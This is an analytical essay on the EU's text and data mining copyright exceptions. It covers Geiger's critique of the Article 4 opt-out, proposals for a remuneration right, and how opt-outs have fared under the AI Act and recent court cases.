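Courts have read the new exceptions fairly generously. In *Kneschke v LAION*, which concerned a dataset of billions of images and captions collected from websites, the Hamburg regional court accepted that assembling the dataset was text and data mining. It also held that the research exception covered this preparatory work, even if others later used the dataset.

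Researchers have been more hesitant. De Bruijn and colleagues interviewed or surveyed Dutch universities, the National Library of the Netherlands, publishers and copyright experts, and finished their research in July 2025. Nearly everyone supported a research exception in principle, and publishers had noticed more mining since the Directive. But universities and libraries were unsure what lawful access covered and how far publishers could restrict it.

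Universities reported that publishers often charged extra for mining material the universities could already access, or set technical limits such as 100 articles a day. Some publishers required researchers to delete their data at the end of a project, even though Article 3(2) allows institutions to keep it and other researchers might need it to check the results. The extra charges fit the authors' 2017 warning that publishers would put a price on mining, but the interviews do not show whether subscription fees rose as a result.

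Contracts remain a problem despite Article 7. The Dutch brief cites a 2024 study by Ana Lazarova of 100 licence contracts, of which only nine permitted mining. The other 91 were unclear about mining, restricted it or prohibited it. A prohibition may have no legal force against a university doing research, but it can still deter the university from mining. Szkalej, who worked on a 2024 study of copyright and research for the European Commission, reports that one research organisation avoided mining tools because its standard agreement with a publisher did not allow them.

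De Bruijn and colleagues conclude that most of the concerns they heard came from publishers' and researchers' limited knowledge of the law. Several participants were generally satisfied with the legal rules and said the difficulties arose in practice, where each contract is negotiated separately and publishers usually have more bargaining power. The copyright expert Paul Keller told them that the exception had not enabled research that was previously impossible. He thought its main benefit was protecting universities against unfair licences.

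This suggests that uncertainty and inconsistent practice have obstructed researchers more than the basic design of Article 3. The evidence is limited to a small group of mostly Dutch institutions, and little is known about how many researchers use text and data mining at all. These problems also stem partly from the Directive's design. Much of the uncertainty comes from the undefined term "lawful access", which the CEIPI authors had criticised in the draft, and publishers can keep using unenforceable terms because the Directive sets no penalty for them.

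The Dutch brief therefore recommends changes to the rules as well as better information. It calls for a clearer definition of lawful access, a fast complaints procedure for researchers and libraries, and penalties for publishers who obstruct mining that Article 3 allows. The Directive ruled out a review before 7 June 2026.

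## Why did Geiger object to the opt-out in Article 4?

Article 4 lets anyone mine text and data, but lets rightholders withdraw that permission. In his 2021 article, Geiger wrote that the exception "would be a major advance" without the opt-out. With it, he thought, a company's freedom to mine depended on publishers who had mostly opposed the exception. He and his co-authors had already suggested protecting rightholders in another way, by letting companies mine but making them pay.

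### How Article 4 works

Article 4 lets anyone mine "lawfully accessible" material for any purpose. The copyright lawyers Shapiro and Hansson point out in *The DSM Copyright Directive* that "lawfully accessible" does not necessarily mean lawfully made available.

The exception in Article 4 covers copying works and extracting data from them. It does not cover publishing the copies, nor does it cover the text and images that a trained AI model produces, as the European Copyright Society's *Copyright and Generative AI* (2025) explains. Miners may keep their copies for as long as the mining requires, but Article 4, unlike Article 3, does not expressly let them store copies to verify their results later.

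The Article 4 exception applies only if the rightholder has not "expressly reserved" the use "in an appropriate manner". If the rightholder says nothing, the use is therefore allowed, which reverses the usual rule in copyright. Under recital 18, what counts as an appropriate reservation depends on where the content is.

For content publicly available online, a reservation must be machine-readable. One common tool is robots.txt, a file that lists the parts of a site that crawlers (programs that collect web pages) should not access. The protocol in *TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep)* (Le Meur, 2024) was designed specifically for Article 4 and can also help miners find the publisher's licensing terms.

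For other content, a contract or a unilateral declaration can be enough to reserve rights. A market research firm that sells its reports as PDF files can do this in the sales contract. If it posts the same reports openly on its website, it also needs a reservation that software can read.

Recital 18 blurs the distinction because it counts a website's terms and conditions among the machine-readable means. Lawyers write these terms for people to read. AI models can now interpret such text, but checking the terms of a million websites is still slower and less reliable than checking for a fixed signal.

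Some miners can ignore an opt-out, because Article 4(4) leaves the research exception in Article 3 intact and recital 18 preserves the older exception for temporary copies. Most others need a licence once the rightholder has opted out.

### Geiger's prediction and his advice to governments

Geiger objected that Article 4 would work only through "the goodwill of rightholders". He thought they would very likely reserve their rights systematically, because they were generally hostile to the exception. Miners could then use some works but not others. He feared that the resulting uncertainty would delay AI development in Europe, while developers in the United States and Japan worked under more flexible rules.

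Rightholders have a good reason to opt out. Reserving their rights takes little effort, and if they don't, they give away permission they might have sold. STM (2024), a trade body for academic publishers, calls machine-readable reservations "strongly advisable". It warns that without them, miners can claim a right to mine everything they can lawfully access, even for commercial purposes.

Many website owners, such as local history societies, are unlikely to sell mining licences and may never have heard of Article 4. But Geiger's concern does not depend on how many owners opt out. If a few large scientific publishers do, a company searching for drug interactions loses the sources it needs most, even if millions of other websites remain open.

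Geiger accepted that the legislature had a legitimate aim, and he mentioned in particular database producers' interest in preventing others from over-exploiting their databases. He objected that the opt-out protects this interest with a veto, when payment might have been enough.

He also asked what counted as an "appropriate" reservation, and whether it had to be technological, contractual or both. Recital 18 partly resolves this by separating public online content from other content. In 2025 the European Copyright Society still wanted the EU to clarify who may opt out and whether an opt-out can apply to works already mined. It also asked whether the reservation must appear where the work is stored or can appear elsewhere, for example on an AI developer's website.

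In a footnote, Geiger advised member states to limit the opt-out when they wrote the Directive into national law. They could require formalities such as registration, or require a reservation to be reasonable. They could also rule that a digital lock alone does not reserve rights. He argued for a narrow reading of the opt-out on the grounds that a legal provision should have a practical effect and that the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of information.

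A register would help miners most, because a start-up could check thousands of works in one place, but it is also the hardest of these ideas to reconcile with the law. Under Recital 18, rightholders can opt out through metadata or website terms without registering. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, also bars states from making the exercise of copyright depend on formalities. Separate registers in each member state would create more work for everyone.

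His point about digital locks has a firmer basis in the text, because Article 4(3) requires an express reservation and a lock that blocks copying is not an express statement about mining. Accepting the point would help miners little, however, since they still could not break the lock. Geiger did not explain what would make a reservation unreasonable, so courts would have to decide case by case, and miners would face more of the uncertainty he wanted to reduce.

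In the abstract of their 2019 chapter, Geiger and colleagues criticise the final text only in general terms and do not mention the opt-out. The prediction and the advice to governments come from the article Geiger wrote alone.

### Payment instead of permission

Geiger, Frosio and Bulayenko had proposed a different compromise in their 2018 article in *IIC* (page 838), which Geiger restated in 2021. The law would allow commercial mining but give rightholders a remuneration right, meaning they could claim payment but not refuse permission. Accepting payment was a concession, because their slogan about reading and mining implied that miners should not have to ask permission or pay again.

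Geiger objected mainly because of the cost of obtaining permission. Machine learning can require copies of a very large number of works, and a developer cannot negotiate with every owner. He did not think every use had to lead to payment, but he considered payment appropriate when, for example, an AI system produces a derivative work (one based on an existing work) in a commercial setting.

Suppose a company wants to mine 50,000 articles from 400 publishers. Under Article 4, it has to check for reservations, then either negotiate with each publisher that has opted out or exclude that publisher's articles. With a remuneration right, the company could copy all the articles, report what it used and pay a fee. A collecting society, an organisation that manages rights for many authors or publishers, could then distribute the money.

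| | Article 4, no reservation | Article 4, with a reservation | Remuneration right |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the company mine? | Yes | Only with a licence | Yes |
| What does it pay for mining? | Nothing | A negotiated price | A standard fee, where one is due |
| Can the rightholder refuse? | Yes, by opting out | Yes | No |
| What does the author receive? | Nothing | A share of any licence fee, if the author's contract provides for one | A share of the standard fee |

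The remuneration right would not be better for every miner or author. A start-up that mines only websites with no opt-out pays nothing under Article 4 but might have to pay under the 2018 proposal. An author who objects to mining on principle could no longer prevent it.

The opt-out can be a poor tool for authors who mainly want to be paid. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The TDM Opt-Out in the EU* calls a reservation that does not lead to a licence "lose-lose", because the developer gets no material and the author gets no money. It also warns that developers will prefer to negotiate with owners of large collections, leaving small publishers and niche works without deals.

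In 2021 Geiger mainly worried that the opt-out would obstruct text and data miners. He later placed more weight on authors. In *Generative AI, Digital Constitutionalism and Copyright* (2023), Geiger and Iaia proposed a statutory licence for training generative AI as a compromise between developers and human creators. According to Infojustice, in 2025 Geiger called the EU's commercial exception "bizarre" and argued that the opt-out leads back to licences controlled by publishers and producers, from which authors rarely benefit.

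The first practical difficulty is setting the fee. ITIF, an American technology policy think tank, argues in its *Comments to European Commission Regarding the Copyright Environment in Europe* that nobody can measure how much each work contributes to a trained model. Without such a measurement, a precise payment for each work is impossible, but a flat fee could still be based on, for example, a company's revenue or the amount of material it copies. A flat fee would be easier to collect, but it would pay the same for valuable and worthless material unless someone set different rates.

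Dividing the money would be just as contentious. ITIF expects most of it to go to large media companies and collecting societies. Geiger, Scalzini and Bossi (2025), in *Time to (Finally) Reinstall the Author in EU Copyright Law*, agree that copyright revenue is often not shared fairly with authors, but they treat this as a reason for remuneration rights. These rights would help authors only if the law reserved a share for them that they could not sign away to a publisher.

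The three-step test is another obstacle to the 2018 proposal. Payment makes it easier to argue that an exception does not unreasonably harm rightholders. But if selling mining licences counts as normal exploitation, a compulsory scheme would replace that business whatever the fee. The European Copyright Society thought that sales of datasets for mining might be relevant to the test. The opt-out encourages publishers to build this licensing market, so it could make the 2018 proposal harder to adopt later.

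In recital 17 of the 2019 Directive, the European Union also told member states not to compensate rightholders for uses under "the text and data mining exceptions". The plural suggests that this includes Article 4, but the EU's reason, that the exception is limited to research bodies and does little harm, fits only Article 3.

### Critics and defenders of the opt-out

The copyright scholar Bernt Hugenholtz had reached a similar conclusion two years earlier, writing in a July 2019 commentary for Wolters Kluwer that the opt-out leaves commercial miners "at the mercy of the content owners". He went further than Geiger by wondering whether European innovation would have been better off without either mining exception. He noted that some scholars would interpret the reproduction right as not covering mining at all. That argument became harder to make once the EU had passed a law that lets rightholders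 forbid mining.

Ted Shapiro, a partner at the law firm Wiggin, thought the EU had weakened copyright. He and Hansson called Article 4 "very broad" and said the software industry in particular had backed it. At a conference recorded in Fordham University School of Law's *EU Copyright Reform* (2019), Shapiro called it "a text and data mining exception on steroids".

Shapiro was concerned with the whole Directive, including its limits on contracts and digital locks, and he acknowledged that most rightholder groups supported its adoption. On Article 4, he and Geiger were considering different works. A large publisher with a legal department can use the opt-out to keep control of its works, but under the exception a photographer who has never heard of the opt-out loses control that copyright used to provide automatically.

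Several research and technology groups defend Article 4 as workable. EARE (2026), a Microsoft-convened alliance that includes library associations and Allied for Startups, wants the EU to improve the existing rules before it writes new ones. It asks for clear, machine-readable opt-outs and more accountability for organisations that reserve rights they may not own. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief funded by Meta, calls the opt-out "balanced" because developers do not need a licence for every work and creators keep some control.

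Not all of these groups consider the opt-out ideal. EARE would also like the EU to consider broader exceptions with fewer restrictions or none. ITIF calls Article 4 a "sound foundation" but would prefer developers to respect opt-outs voluntarily in return for protection from liability. The groups wrote when compulsory payment was under discussion, and ITIF defended Article 4 largely as an alternative to it. Geiger and Hugenholtz had compared Article 4 with American law, which allows more freedom.

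### How the opt-out has fared

The opt-out became more important when companies began to train generative AI on material from the web. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy to identify and respect reservations under Article 4(3). Recital 106 extends this duty to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the training took place. According to Open Future (2026), companies that sign the related code of practice, published in July 2025, also commit to using crawlers that follow robots.txt.

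Court rulings have left much about the opt-out unsettled. The Hamburg regional court decided the LAION case in 2024 under the research exception, which has no opt-out. In *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian court asked the European Court of Justice about a chatbot's use of news articles. Advocate General Szpunar (2026) considered the questions about training hypothetical and therefore inadmissible, but examined them anyway. He concluded that training involves reproduction and that the three-step test does not require a different reading of the mining exception. His opinion does not bind the Court. It also concerned an exception with an opt-out, so it does not settle whether a compulsory paid scheme would pass the three-step test.

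A study for the European Parliament (2025) found a mismatch between AI training and the mining exceptions, and called for harmonised opt-outs. In March 2026 the Parliament adopted a resolution on copyright and generative AI by 460 votes to 71. The Commission then opened a consultation on possible copyright measures, with a deadline of 3 November 2026 (The Brussels Times, *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation*, 2026). Creative Commons' response, *Key Issues* (2026), proposes a common standard and an EU register of opt-outs. A single register would avoid the national fragmentation that Geiger's 2021 suggestion risked.

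Geiger's prediction has held in part. The European Copyright Society reported in 2025 that collecting societies and publishers were announcing more and more general reservations, and that AI training was in effect moving towards licensing as the default. This fits his expectation about large rightholders, but it does not confirm that opting out has become systematic, because it does not show what share of all works carry a reservation. He also expected reservations to stop miners, but Creative Commons complains that tools such as robots.txt are not respected, which suggests that some reservations have had less effect than he feared.
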